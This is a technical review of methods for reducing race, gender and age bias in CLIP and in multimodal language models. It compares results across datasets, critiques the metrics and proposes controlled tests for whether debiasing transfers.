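Both losses contribute to the reduction in bias. With ViT-B/16 trained on FairFace, the full method lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.218 to 0.080. MaxSkew fell only to 0.167 without the counterfactual text and to 0.095 without the alignment.

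The researchers also introduced the *ABLE* score, short for Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation:

ABLE = 2 / (1 / accuracy + 1 / exp(−MaxSkew))

ABLE is the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and exp(−MaxSkew), so a very low value for either lowers the score. exp(−MaxSkew) is 1 for a perfectly even result and 0.5 when the most favoured group has twice its proper share. The original ViT-B/16 has an accuracy of 0.683 and a gender MaxSkew of 0.218, which give an ABLE of 73.9%.

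### Testing on other collections of photographs

The researchers trained on one face collection and tested on the other, as well as on FACET, a set of full-body photographs of people in everyday settings. *Supplementary Materials for Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, by Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, adds results for race and explains the set-up. They held out a tenth of each face collection for testing, used a tenth of FACET, and calculated MaxSkew from the top 1,000 photographs for each query.

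The table shows results for ViT-B/16 with FairFace as the training set. The middle columns give MaxSkew. The researchers did not test race on FACET.

| Attribute and method | FairFace | UTKFace | FACET | ImageNet accuracy | ABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, original CLIP | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 | 68.3% | 73.9% |
| Gender, CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 | 68.0% | 77.6% |
| Gender, Biased-prompts | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.460 | 65.1% | 73.8% |
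| Gender, joint method | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 | 68.1% | 78.4% |
| Age, original CLIP | 0.657 | 0.421 | 0.744 | 68.3% | 58.9% |
| Age, CLIP-clip | 0.647 | 0.402 | 0.742 | 68.0% | 59.2% |
| Age, Biased-prompts | 0.777 | 0.578 | 0.635 | 66.4% | 54.3% |
| Age, joint method | 0.608 | 0.377 | 0.738 | 68.3% | 60.6% |
| Race, original CLIP | 0.528 | 0.575 | – | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| Race, CLIP-clip | 0.500 | 0.578 | – | 65.1% | 62.8% |
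| Race, Biased-prompts | 0.485 | 0.587 | – | 67.0% | 64.2% |
| Race, joint method | 0.353 | 0.378 | – | 68.1% | 69.1% |

The joint method transferred well between face collections. Across four sizes of CLIP and both training sets, it lowered MaxSkew for gender and age by an average of 0.047 on new photographs from the training collection and 0.041 on the other face collection. On FACET, the average reduction was only 0.010, nearly all of it for gender.

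It was also fairly reliable. With race included, it raised MaxSkew in none of the 24 tests on the training collection and in 7 of the 40 tests on other collections, and six of those seven rises were 0.01 or less. CLIP-clip raised MaxSkew in 8 of the 24 tests and 18 of the 40.

The joint method's one large failure was with ViT-H/14, the largest CLIP in the study. Training on UTKFace lowered its race MaxSkew on UTKFace from 0.548 to 0.415 but raised it on FairFace from 0.538 to 0.761. The most favoured race's share of the FairFace results rose from 1.7 to 2.1 times an equal share. Yet this model has the highest ABLE in the UTKFace race experiments, 71.4%, because the researchers calculate ABLE from bias on the training collection.

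ABLE therefore does not measure whether debiasing transfers. For gender with ViT-B/16, the joint method raised the score from 73.9% to 78.4%. If the formula used MaxSkew on FACET instead, the score would rise from 65.0% to 66.0%.

### Why the FACET scores barely moved

FACET's scores may be insensitive to debiasing because Zhang and colleagues compare each group's share of the results with an equal share, whatever the mix of people in the collection. They don't mention rebalancing FACET. If three-quarters of the people in it were men, a model that picked photographs at random would have a gender MaxSkew of ln(0.75 / 0.5) = 0.41. Removing all of CLIP's gender bias would then leave a score close to the ones in the table. The same could apply to age, where a MaxSkew of 0.744 means one of the three age groups fills about 70% of the results.

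A method that aims for equal numbers can get past this limit. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* adjusts CLIP's text encoder for each query, rewarding results from underrepresented groups, and then resets it. It learns to recognise the groups from labelled faces. With labelled faces from UTKFace, it cut ViT-B/16's gender MaxSkew on FACET from 0.478 to 0.053. However, it optimises for nearly what the test measures, since it balances the top 1,024 photographs and MaxSkew counts the top 1,000. It also takes about 467 milliseconds per query, compared with 4.5 for the original CLIP.

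The same method hardly changed the age score, from 0.744 to 0.742. The researchers suggest that gender is visible in hair and clothing as well as in the face, whereas age depends on fine facial detail that is lost at a distance or in a blurred picture. That is plausible. An uneven mix of ages alone can't explain the result, because the method was meant to correct for it.

### Whether training on faces is the problem

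Pang, Qiao and colleagues, in *CABIN* (2025), argue that debiasing methods generalise poorly because they train on image collections centred on faces, and often test on similar ones. They instead use 10 million ordinary captioned images to train a small network that converts CLIP's representation of a caption into that of a matching image. They then convert pairs of captions such as "a photo of a male nurse" and "a photo of a female nurse", take the difference between the results, and remove that direction from the representation of any new picture.

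The paper also describes a "backdoor adjustment", which averages the model's predictions over social groups. But in the printed formula, the prediction is the same for every group, so averaging changes nothing. Any benefit must come from removing the directions, unless the code differs from the formula.

Pang and colleagues compared CABIN with DeAR and SFID, two methods they classify as relying on face data. The table averages their MaxSkew results over race, gender and age and over two versions of CLIP.

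| Test set | Original CLIP | DeAR | SFID | CABIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| FACET | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| PATA | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Flickr30K | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

CABIN has the lowest average on all four collections and loses little accuracy. With ViT-B/32, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 58.9% to 58.6%. This is good evidence for the method but not for the argument behind it. If training on faces were the problem, DeAR and SFID should have worked better on FairFace than on pictures with more context, but they lowered MaxSkew slightly more on the other three collections.

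A direct test would train CABIN's network once on ordinary images and once on faces, keeping everything else the same, but Pang and colleagues don't report one. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* comes closer, though it uses a different method and a multimodal language model. It compares the same kind of synthetic pictures with and without backgrounds. The cropped faces gave slightly better results, by 0.4 percentage points on gender questions and 1.0 on age questions. Backgrounds may make it harder to isolate the features that represent a person's group.

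### Comparing CLIP with multimodal language models

The only real photographs in Cheng and colleagues' tests were cropped faces. The CLIP studies tested on VisoGender and PATA, which show people in context, and found that training on synthetic counterfactuals generally lowered bias there too. But they could have missed the kind of failure that Cheng and colleagues found in Qwen-VL on FairFace, because it appeared only in MinSkew, which neither Howard and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report.

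A developer also can't assume that a debiased CLIP will make a multimodal language model built on it less biased. *From Global to Local* used 29 versions of CLIP to build models that write captions and answer questions about images. The researchers compared each CLIP's bias with that of the model built on it, across 28 combinations of measure, task and social attribute, and found no consistent relationship. The versions of CLIP became more alike once adapted to the same frozen language model, which may have removed their original differences in bias. None of the CLIP versions had been debiased with counterfactual images.

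The researchers also found that a model's bias depends on which photographs they search. One version of CLIP had the fourth-lowest gender bias of the 29 models on a whole collection, but the highest on the collection's pictures of people with guitars. A fall in average bias on PATA or FairFace could hide a similar exception.

MaxSkew scores are not comparable between CLIP and multimodal language models, because the metric measures skew in search rankings for CLIP and in answers for multimodal language models. For the latter, the score also depends on the list of options.

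Studies of CLIP report different bias scores for the same model before debiasing. For gender on FairFace, the untreated ViT-B/32 has a MaxSkew of 0.14 according to Zhang and colleagues, 0.24 according to Abdel Magid and colleagues and 0.40 according to Pang and colleagues. They prepared the photographs differently, and Pang and colleagues count only predictions above a confidence threshold. Pang and colleagues' printed formula also has the two shares the wrong way round, although they interpret the score in the usual way. The score also depends on the queries. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, the original ViT-B/16 scored 0.22 with adjectives and 0.34 with occupations.

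## Debiasing one attribute and testing the others

A developer who trains a model against gender bias also needs to know how the training affects its race and age bias. Unlike the earlier transfer tests, which changed the concepts or the pictures, a test of this effect changes the social attribute and can keep the same concept, such as "nurse". Neither of the two main studies of counterfactual images included such a test. Studies of other debiasing methods suggest that bias usually falls most for the targeted attribute, while bias for other attributes sometimes falls and sometimes rises. Targeting several attributes together has worked better than targeting one.

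### The test that counterfactual images allow

Howard and colleagues don't report testing a model on a different attribute pair from the one it was trained on. They came closest when they tested the CLIP model trained on race and gender on PATA, which also has age labels. A separate age score would have shown whether the training also reduced age bias, but they report a single average and don't say whether it includes age. Cheng and colleagues varied race, gender and age in every training set, so none of their experiments leaves one of these attributes out of training.

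Debiasing a model on some attributes could reduce or increase its bias on others. A model that learns to recognise nurses by their uniforms should rely less on every personal attribute. But a set of images that balances race and gender can still leave another attribute correlated with an occupation. Howard and colleagues noticed that most of their generated opera singers, security guards and umpires looked overweight. Training on these images could strengthen the model's association between body size and those occupations.

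### FairLLaVA and chest X-ray reports

In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) tested single-attribute debiasing in a multimodal language model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Bias here means that the reports are more accurate for some groups of patients than for others. White patients are the largest group in the data, but reports on Black patients almost always score best, so unequal group sizes don't explain the difference.

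This is not counterfactual-image training. The X-rays are real, and none has a counterpart showing the same chest with a different race, age or gender. The method instead tries to remove information about the patient's group from the model's internal representation:

1. The language model processes the X-ray, and the training program takes the list of numbers, h, that one of its middle layers produces.
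2. A small classifier learns to predict the patient's group from h.
3. The program freezes the classifier and adjusts the model's connecting module and a LoRA add-on until the classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. The ordinary loss keeps the reports accurate.

The penalty in the third step is

average of ln φ(a_i | h_i) − average of ln φ(a_i | h_j)

where φ(a_i | h_i) is the probability the classifier gives to patient i's true group, and h_j comes from a different patient. Suppose half the patients are women and the classifier always gives 90% to the right gender. The penalty is then about 1.10. If it gives 50% to each gender for everyone, the penalty is zero.

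Bhosale and colleagues trained four models, one each to reduce race, age and gender bias and one to reduce all three. For each attribute, they measured the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups while holding the other two attributes fixed. For example, they compared age groups only among patients of the same race and gender. The first number in each cell is the gap in RadGraph-F1, which measures whether a report contains the right findings in the right places. The second is the gap in GREEN, which uses a language model to score clinically significant errors. Both are on a scale of 0 to 100, and smaller gaps are fairer. Bold marks the targeted attribute.

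| Attribute debiased | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-Rad, an existing model) | 3.59 / 6.30 | 10.38 / 17.28 | 1.17 / 3.54 |
| Race | **2.98 / 4.59** | 9.06 / 16.88 | 1.41 / 1.84 |
| Age | 4.12 / 6.37 | **8.17 / 14.88** | 1.61 / 3.03 |
| Gender | 2.89 / 6.01 | 9.29 / 16.04 | **1.18 / 1.81** |
| All three | **3.26 / 4.78** | **7.33 / 12.89** | **1.08 / 2.74** |

Bhosale and colleagues conclude that the gap for an attribute shrinks most when training targets that attribute. Among the three single-attribute models, this is true of five of the six measurements. The exception is the race gap on RadGraph-F1, which was slightly smaller after gender debiasing than after race debiasing.

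Debiasing one attribute made the targeted gaps 21% smaller on average than LLaVA-Rad's, and the untargeted gaps only 4% smaller. Eight of the 12 untargeted gaps shrank and four grew. Debiasing age caused three of the four increases, in both race gaps and one gender gap. The model trained on all three attributes had smaller gaps than LLaVA-Rad on every measure, although debiasing race alone reduced the race gaps more.

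These numbers are noisy. The supplement lists only 87 test cases from patients under 45, an average of fewer than nine for each combination of the five race groups and two genders, and the table of gaps has no error bars. A difference like 2.89 against 2.98 is too small to be meaningful. The overall pattern is more believable, partly because a second experiment supports it. Bhosale and colleagues trained against all three attributes in three settings, each with triple weight on a different attribute. Each attribute scored best on both measures in the setting that gave it triple weight.

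The main paper is harder to interpret. Its text says that targeting one attribute typically degrades the scores of the other two, while the caption of the same table describes "beneficial spillover to others". The scores in question are equity-scaled:

equity-scaled score = overall quality / (1 + gap)

With an overall quality of 28, a gap of 0.1 gives a score of 25.5 and a gap of 1 gives 14, so when the gap is small, a small change in it can change the score a lot. The score also rises if the reports get better and the gap stays the same. On RadGraph-F1, the race-debiased model had a higher equity-scaled score for gender (27.33) than the gender-debiased model (23.09). According to the supplement, such results occur because the score mixes quality with fairness and because attributes are correlated in the patient data. The gaps measured with other attributes held fixed are therefore better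 evidence.

### Switching off one attribute's features in CLIP

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* reports a similar test on CLIP of DebiasLens, a method that rewrites image features and switches off the entries for a social group. The researchers targeted one attribute at a time and measured MaxSkew on FairFace for all three attributes. They also switched off randomly chosen entries, a control that most of the fine-tuning studies lack. The table gives MaxSkew with the method at full strength.

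| Bias measured | Random entries off | Gender entries off | Age entries off | Race entries off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Age | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.727 | 0.878 |
| Race | 0.576 | 0.568 | 0.630 | 0.435 |

Switching off the targeted entries lowered age MaxSkew by 19% and race MaxSkew by 24% relative to the control. For gender, it made no real difference, and switching off the age entries worked better. The researchers found that 40% of the age entries also respond to gender, and FairFace's age groups contain uneven numbers of men and women.

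Switching off the age entries also raised race MaxSkew from 0.576 to 0.630. In a milder setting, which mixes the rewritten features with the originals, switching them off lowered race MaxSkew slightly, from 0.610 to 0.591. Whether debiasing age reduces or increases racial bias can therefore depend on how strongly the developer applies the correction.

In the supplement to this paper, gender MaxSkew fell relative to the original CLIP by 8.0% when the method targeted gender, 8.1% when it targeted age and 7.9% when it targeted race. Most of the fall probably comes from rewriting the features at all, rather than from transfer between attributes, since random entries did about as well as gender entries in the controlled test.

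In the supplement's results, targeting all three attributes reduced bias the most, by 11.4% for gender, 19.5% for age and 12.0% for race. Combining the attributes made the most difference for racial bias, which fell by only 6.4% when the method targeted race alone.

Some attributes may also be harder to isolate than others. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) found that removing four small components of CLIP lowered its overall gender bias in classifying occupations but shifted some of the bias from "doctor" to "nurse". Removing the candidate components for age had weaker and less consistent effects. The paper suggests that CLIP encodes age bias more diffusely than gender bias.

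Image generators are a different kind of model, but debiasing them on one attribute can also increase or reduce diversity in others. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), debiasing pictures of nurses by gender also made them more diverse in ethnicity and age. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), making pictures of athletes more ethnically diverse made them less diverse in gender, because the generator drew South Asian athletes mostly as men.

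### The No Free Lunch study of text-only models

The broadest count of such side effects comes from text-only language models. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each of the 160 experiments targeted gender, profession, religion or race and measured the effect on all four. Profession is closer to a social concept than to a social attribute, so part of the study concerns transfer between concepts and attributes.

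All four methods work on models that have already finished training:

- **Logit steering** removes a "bias direction" from the model's activations at one layer.
- **Activation patching**, as used here, removes the same direction at the last five layers.
- **Prompt debiasing** adds an instruction to avoid the targeted stereotype.
- **BiasEdit** changes a small part of the model's weights so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences become equally likely.

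The test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence about a person and three possible continuations: a stereotyped one, an anti-stereotyped one and an unrelated one. The stereotype score, S, is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more likely than the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score is the percentage in which it prefers a related continuation to the unrelated one. StereoSet combines them as

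ICAT = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

ICAT improved significantly for the targeted category in only 20.6% of experiments. For the untargeted categories, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of evaluations (about 151 of 480). The average changes were modest. For example, targeting race lowered ICAT by 1.70 points on race and 3.20 on profession.

Chand and colleagues treat this as evidence that reducing one bias often worsens others. But ICAT can also fall because coherence falls, with no change in bias. A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has an ICAT of 72. If coherence falls to 86 and the stereotype score stays at 60, ICAT falls by 3.2 points, the same as the average loss on profession. If coherence stays at 90, a rise in the stereotype score to about 61.8 lowers ICAT by the same amount.

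General damage to the models plausibly explains much of the harm, since the methods often failed on their own targets too. Targeting profession lowered ICAT on profession by 3.16 points on average, and coherence fell in seven of the ten models. But the paper also plots stereotype scores separately, and many interventions that reduced the targeted stereotype increased another, so some of the spillover is real. Religion showed the biggest swings in both directions, but it has only 78 test items, so a change in one moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

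This study shows that developers should test untargeted attributes, but its 31.5% figure doesn't estimate how often debiasing with counterfactual images would cause harm. The models it tested had no image input. Three of the four methods left the models' weights unchanged, and the fourth, BiasEdit, made a small edit to one layer instead of fine-tuning the model.

### Fine-tuning text models on gender alone

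Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) come closer in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* by fine-tuning three language models on gender questions from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about two people. Half the questions include enough information to choose between the people. The rest don't, so the right answer is "unknown" or something similar. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

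Average accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. Results were more mixed on the questions with too little information. The table gives the change in accuracy on those questions, in percentage points.

| Attribute tested | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (held-out questions) | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race or ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Age | +1.9 | +6.4 | +8.4 |
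| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |

In all three models, gender training therefore improved results on race and age but worsened them on physical appearance. Paraschou and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy on appearance questions that don't contain the answer as worse bias on an untargeted attribute. The models may instead have become more likely to name a person, which would fit the rise in accuracy of 25.1, 20.3 and 8.8 points on appearance questions that do contain the answer. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the new wrong answers followed stereotypes or were split evenly between the two people.

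The result on appearance suggests that a model trained on the race-and-gender segment of SocialCounterfactuals could improve on age and still get worse on body size.

### Combined groups

Checking each attribute separately can also miss bias involving combinations of attributes. If a search returns images of 50 Black men and 50 white women, the results are evenly split by race and by gender but include no Black women or white men. The supplement to the DebiasLens paper describes its test as intersectional, but it reports separate scores for gender, age and race.

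Bias on one attribute can also depend on another. Howard and colleagues found that CLIP's gender skew was nearly twice as large in pictures of Indian people as in pictures of Latino people. A method that lowers average gender skew could still leave most of it in place for one race.

*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* treats each combination of attributes, such as Black women, as its own group and balances all the groups at once. This reduced gender MaxSkew by 36.8% and race MaxSkew by 33.7% without a separate correction for each attribute. But the number of groups grows quickly with each added attribute. Two genders, four races and three age groups make 24, and the researchers warn that their estimate of each group's share may become less reliable with more groups.

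## Why transfer fails, and checks that tell the causes apart

Debiasing could fail to transfer because the training concepts are too narrow, the test images look unfamiliar, the model learned the task instead of fairness, the test has different base rates or answer options, or the scores are noisy. Researchers have demonstrated each of these problems, though often in text or medical models. Whether they caused the failures described so far is still mostly a guess, because the cross-dataset tests changed several things at once.

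| Possible cause | What researchers have demonstrated | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow coverage | Text models trained on one kind of edit do worse on others | That it limits debiasing with images |
| Image shift | Objects and backgrounds change measured gender bias | That it made Qwen-VL worse on FairFace |
| Task learning | Counterfactual text can teach new shortcuts | That it explains most of the fall in Skew on CMSC |
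| Base rates and options | Fairness corrections fail between hospital units | That the same happens between image datasets |
| Noise | Scores based on differences between groups are too high on average | That it explains any large failure |

### Narrow coverage

Counterfactual training may weaken only the associations that its images cover. A model that has learned not to use gender to predict "pleasant" might still use it to predict "nurse".

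The clearest evidence comes from text. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied sentences that people had edited slightly to reverse the right answer. For example, if a text describes two children eating pizza, the statement "two children are eating something" is true, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false. A model trained on such pairs may learn to check only the verb, and then miss an edit that changes "two" to "three".

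Joshi and He trained RoBERTa, a text model, on sets of 1,400 examples. Half of each set was original and half was edited, with only one kind of edit per set. They compared these models with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
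| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Joshi and He found that training on examples edited by inserting words raised accuracy on that kind of edit by 4 points but lowered accuracy on negation by 14. Training on examples with whole phrases replaced, the broadest kind of edit, transferred better. Adding more kinds of edit also raised accuracy on a separate dataset, even though the training set stayed at 1,400 examples.

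The comparison with images is imperfect because the text edits change something that should determine the answer, while counterfactual images change something that shouldn't. Joshi and He also show, in a simple mathematical model, that training can remove reliance on an irrelevant clue that nobody edited if the edits cover all the relevant ones.

On CMSC, concept groups left out of training improved about 70% as much as the trained group, which rules out the most extreme version of this explanation, that debiasing affects only the concepts it covers. Training on all 18 concepts worked much better on other datasets than training on one group, but the full set also has about three times as many images, which could explain some of the gain.

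To isolate breadth, a researcher could set aside six CMSC concepts for testing and build training sets of equal size from the other twelve. Each training set would have 360 scenes in seven racial versions, or 2,520 images:

- one concept with 360 scenes
- three concepts with 120 scenes each
- six concepts with 60 scenes each
- twelve concepts with 30 scenes each

All the models would train for the same number of steps. The researcher should repeat the narrower sets with different concepts, in case one concept transfers unusually well. If narrow coverage is the cause, bias on the six unseen concepts should fall further as the number of training concepts rises. If the amount of training matters instead, all four sets should reduce that bias about equally. The comparison is useful only if bias also falls on the training concepts, and with so few images that may require a higher learning rate.

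### From synthetic scenes to real faces

A model may learn to ignore gender in generated workplace scenes but not in real photographs of faces. Debiasing on CMSC could fail to transfer to FairFace because FairFace's images are real photographs, or because they show little of people's clothes and surroundings.

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* tested how well a person's gender can be predicted from the rest of a photo. The researchers balanced four collections of real photographs by gender and trained classifiers on everything except the person. With the person blacked out, the classifiers were right 58% to 66% of the time. With only a list of the objects in the picture, they were right 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

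The researchers then altered the photographs without hiding anyone's gender and measured the models' gender bias again. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's bias score by an average of 20%. A weak background blur changed its score on one collection by 166%, but LLaVA-1.5's by only 6%. On another collection, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when objects were missing.

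The largest percentages partly reflect small starting scores. If the gap between men and women is 2 percentage points, a change of 3.3 points is reported as 166%, and the formula doesn't show whether the gap grew or reversed. Still, the study shows that a bias score on real photographs can depend heavily on things other than gender. A debiased model could treat men and women identically in the same setting and still get a poor score because the photographs show them in different settings.

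Other evidence suggests that the synthetic look of the images matters less. In *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues measured how often models gave fair answers about pairs of people, such as answering "Unknown" when there wasn't enough information to answer. Across models, scores on generated and real pictures correlated at 0.98. Changing the brightness, contrast, compression or size hardly affected the scores, but adding visual noise lowered them for some models. *VIGNETTE* (2025) also found closely matching bias on synthetic images and on real photographs from PATA.

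These results show that synthetic images can be good for measuring bias, but not that a correction learned from them will work on real photographs. A correlation across models is also weak evidence about small changes within one model. The models Chen, Cai and colleagues tested had scores from under 1% to about 90%, so the ranking could stay almost the same even if debiasing worked on only one kind of picture.

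In Qwen-VL, bias on occupations fell in synthetic scenes but rose on FairFace after the same training, so a change in the images is a good candidate for that failure. To find out which change matters, a researcher could test the same model on four sets of pictures with the same occupations and answer options:

| | Whole scene | Cropped face |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | SocialCounterfactuals pictures | The same pictures, cropped |
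| Real | Workplace photographs with edited faces | The same photographs, cropped |

The face-edited photographs from Chen, Huang and colleagues could serve as the real scenes. If debiasing works on both sets of whole scenes but on neither set of faces, the problem is the missing context in the face images. If it works on both synthetic sets but on neither real set, the model's correction depends on the look of generated images. The edited faces are partly synthetic, so the researcher should also test some unedited photographs.

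### Learning the task instead of fairness

Better recognition can lower Skew without removing a stereotype. This can easily happen on CMSC because many of its concepts are shown with props. In Cheng and colleagues' published prompts, a tool user stands in a workshop with a wrench or hammer, a scientist wears a lab coat, and a chef is surrounded by fresh ingredients. Cropped face images contain none of these props.

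A model can also look fair because fine-tuning changed how often it gives each answer. If it answered "teacher" for almost every face, every group would get that label about equally often.

Research on text shows that counterfactual data can itself teach models shortcuts. Joshi and He found that people editing examples often reversed the answer by adding a word such as "not", which made negation an even stronger clue to contradiction than in ordinary data. On sentences where this clue was misleading, models trained on the edited data were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 57.5% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

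Another useful check is to compare counterfactual data with the same amount of ordinary data, because a gain may come from the added data rather than the edits. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited sentences improved results on other datasets, but no more than adding a similar number of unedited ones.

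Bias fell on CMSC groups left out of training and on FairFace, which is evidence against better recognition as the full explanation. However, a new answering habit could have produced either drop.

Three quick checks need no further training:

- **Hide the props.** The researcher blacks out the uniform, tools or laptop and asks again. If the gap between men and women returns, the model still relies on gender when better clues are missing.
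- **Use a blank picture.** If the model now answers "teacher" to a blank picture much more often than it did before training, its habits have changed. Chen, Cai and colleagues used blank pictures to measure how much bias comes from the language part of a model, and found that it explained most of the variation between models.
- **Change the wording.** The researcher removes the reference to race, gender and age from the question, rephrases it and shuffles the answer options. A real reduction in bias should survive all of these changes.

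The strongest check is to train control models for the same number of steps as the counterfactual model, on equally many images.

| Model | Training images | What it learns that the model above it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Format control | Photographs of objects, with multiple-choice answers | How to answer in the required format |
| Recognition control | The counterfactual images with heads blacked out | What the scenes and props mean |
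| Counterfactual model | The full counterfactual images | That different people can have the same label |

If the format control reduces bias as much as the counterfactual model does, practice with the question is enough to explain the reduction. If only the recognition control matches the counterfactual model, the model has mainly learned what the scenes look like. A larger reduction in the counterfactual model than in either control would be evidence that seeing different people matters.

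The recognition control is imperfect because hands and clothing still give clues to a person's group. Removing the head also removes most of what makes a picture recognisable as showing a compassionate person, so the control works best for concepts with clear props. Another option is to train on people from a single group, as suggested earlier for Qwen-VL, but each of the 28 groups in CMSC has only about 1,700 training images.

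### Different base rates and answer options

A model can treat people equally in similar pictures and still get different bias scores on two datasets, because the datasets contain different mixes of pictures. Suppose a model answers "nurse" for 90% of people in medical uniforms and 20% of those in ordinary clothes, whatever their gender. If one dataset has 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group wear uniforms, the model calls 55 men and 55 women nurses, so Skew is zero.

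In the second dataset, 80 of the 100 women and 40 of the 100 men wear uniforms. The same model, with its behaviour unchanged, now calls 76 women and 48 men nurses, giving a Skew of 0.20 for women and −0.26 for men.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, found similar failures in medicine. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions on patients in the United States. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on US patients, but by 12.86 points on patients in Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, had different conditions and sent different numbers of photographs, so no single change explains the gap.

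In Schrouff and colleagues' second case, a deliberate correction failed to transfer. A model used patients' records to predict who would stay in intensive care for more than three days. In general intensive care units, its accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups. Adjusting the predictions to equalise error rates across ages cut the gap to 0.8 points there, but the same adjustment increased the gap to 11.4 points in specialised heart units. A correction can backfire like this when the pattern of bias differs between places. Before the adjustment, the model performed poorly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but unusually well for them in the heart units.

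Schrouff and colleagues also describe when a fairness measure will stay the same in a new setting. Demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives each group a certain answer, stays the same if each group's inputs have the same distribution in both datasets. For gender, this means that pictures of women are similar in both datasets, and so are pictures of men.

Skew is closely related to demographic parity. FairFace has no true concept labels, so the natural reference is a group's share of all the faces. For group a and label c, Skew is then

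ln [P(a | label c) / P(a)] = ln [P(label c | a) / P(label c)]

The right-hand side compares how often the model gives the label to group a with how often it gives the label to everyone. CMSC's scenes and FairFace's cropped faces look very different within every group, so a low Skew on CMSC doesn't guarantee a low Skew on FairFace. Rebalancing the numbers of men and women wouldn't fix this, because the pictures within each group would still differ.

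Differences in base rates and answer options can't by themselves explain why Qwen-VL became worse on FairFace after training. Cheng and colleagues used the same faces before and after, and presumably the same options, so the decline must come from a change in the model. But those differences could explain why a change that helped on CMSC did harm on FairFace.

A researcher can separate the effect of the labels from that of the pictures by testing each set of labels on the other set of pictures. Cheng and colleagues did not test CMSC concepts on FairFace or occupations on CMSC images. If bias on FairFace falls for the CMSC concepts but not for occupations, the new labels are the problem. If it falls for neither, the pictures are a better explanation.

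Researchers should keep the list of options the same wherever possible. Asking about one concept at a time, with "yes", "no" and "can't tell" as the answers, prevents the choice of one occupation from ruling out another. Researchers should also publish how many people from each group received each label, so that readers can recalculate the scores for a different mix of groups.

### Noise and extreme scores

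Some apparent failures may be due to chance, and metrics other than Skew also have the noise floor described earlier. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) tested several ways to summarise differences between groups, including the largest difference and the variance. In simulations, all of them exaggerated the true differences.

*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a correction for the variance:

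corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

Suppose an unbiased model gives a label to 20% of people of every race in the long run, and a researcher tests it on 100 people from each of seven races. The standard error of each rate is 4 percentage points, so the expected variance between the observed rates is 0.04² = 0.0016. The correction subtracts about 0.0016, leaving roughly zero. The workshop slides replace negative corrected variances with zero, which makes the estimate slightly too high on average. A researcher averaging over many concepts should keep the negative values until after averaging.

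Four training runs gave similar results, so an unlucky run probably doesn't explain Qwen-VL's failure on FairFace. But if the model rarely uses some occupation labels, a few missing faces could produce very low MinSkews in every run.

Repeated training runs and resampled test images measure different kinds of noise, so a researcher needs both. With five runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 1.24 standard deviations in each direction. If MinSkew has a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, a change of 0.05 is too small to interpret.

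For the test images, the researcher can bootstrap as described earlier, resampling whole counterfactual sets. Each resample should include the same sets for the original and fine-tuned models, so that the interval is for the change in bias. FairFace has no matched sets, so the researcher would resample individual faces there.

### A test plan for a developer

Suppose a developer wants to use CMSC to reduce race, gender and age bias in a multimodal language model. Before training, the developer replaces the faulty pictures of older people labelled "university" and sets aside six concepts, two from each group. "Career" and "earning money" should either both be set aside or both be used for training, because the prompts for both describe a person in a suit at a desk with a laptop and documents.

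The developer tests on five sets of images. It uses CMSC only for race, because the scenes in that set don't match across gender or age.

| Test images | What is new | Attributes scored |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes of the 12 training concepts | The scenes | Race |
| The six concepts set aside | The scenes and concepts | Race |
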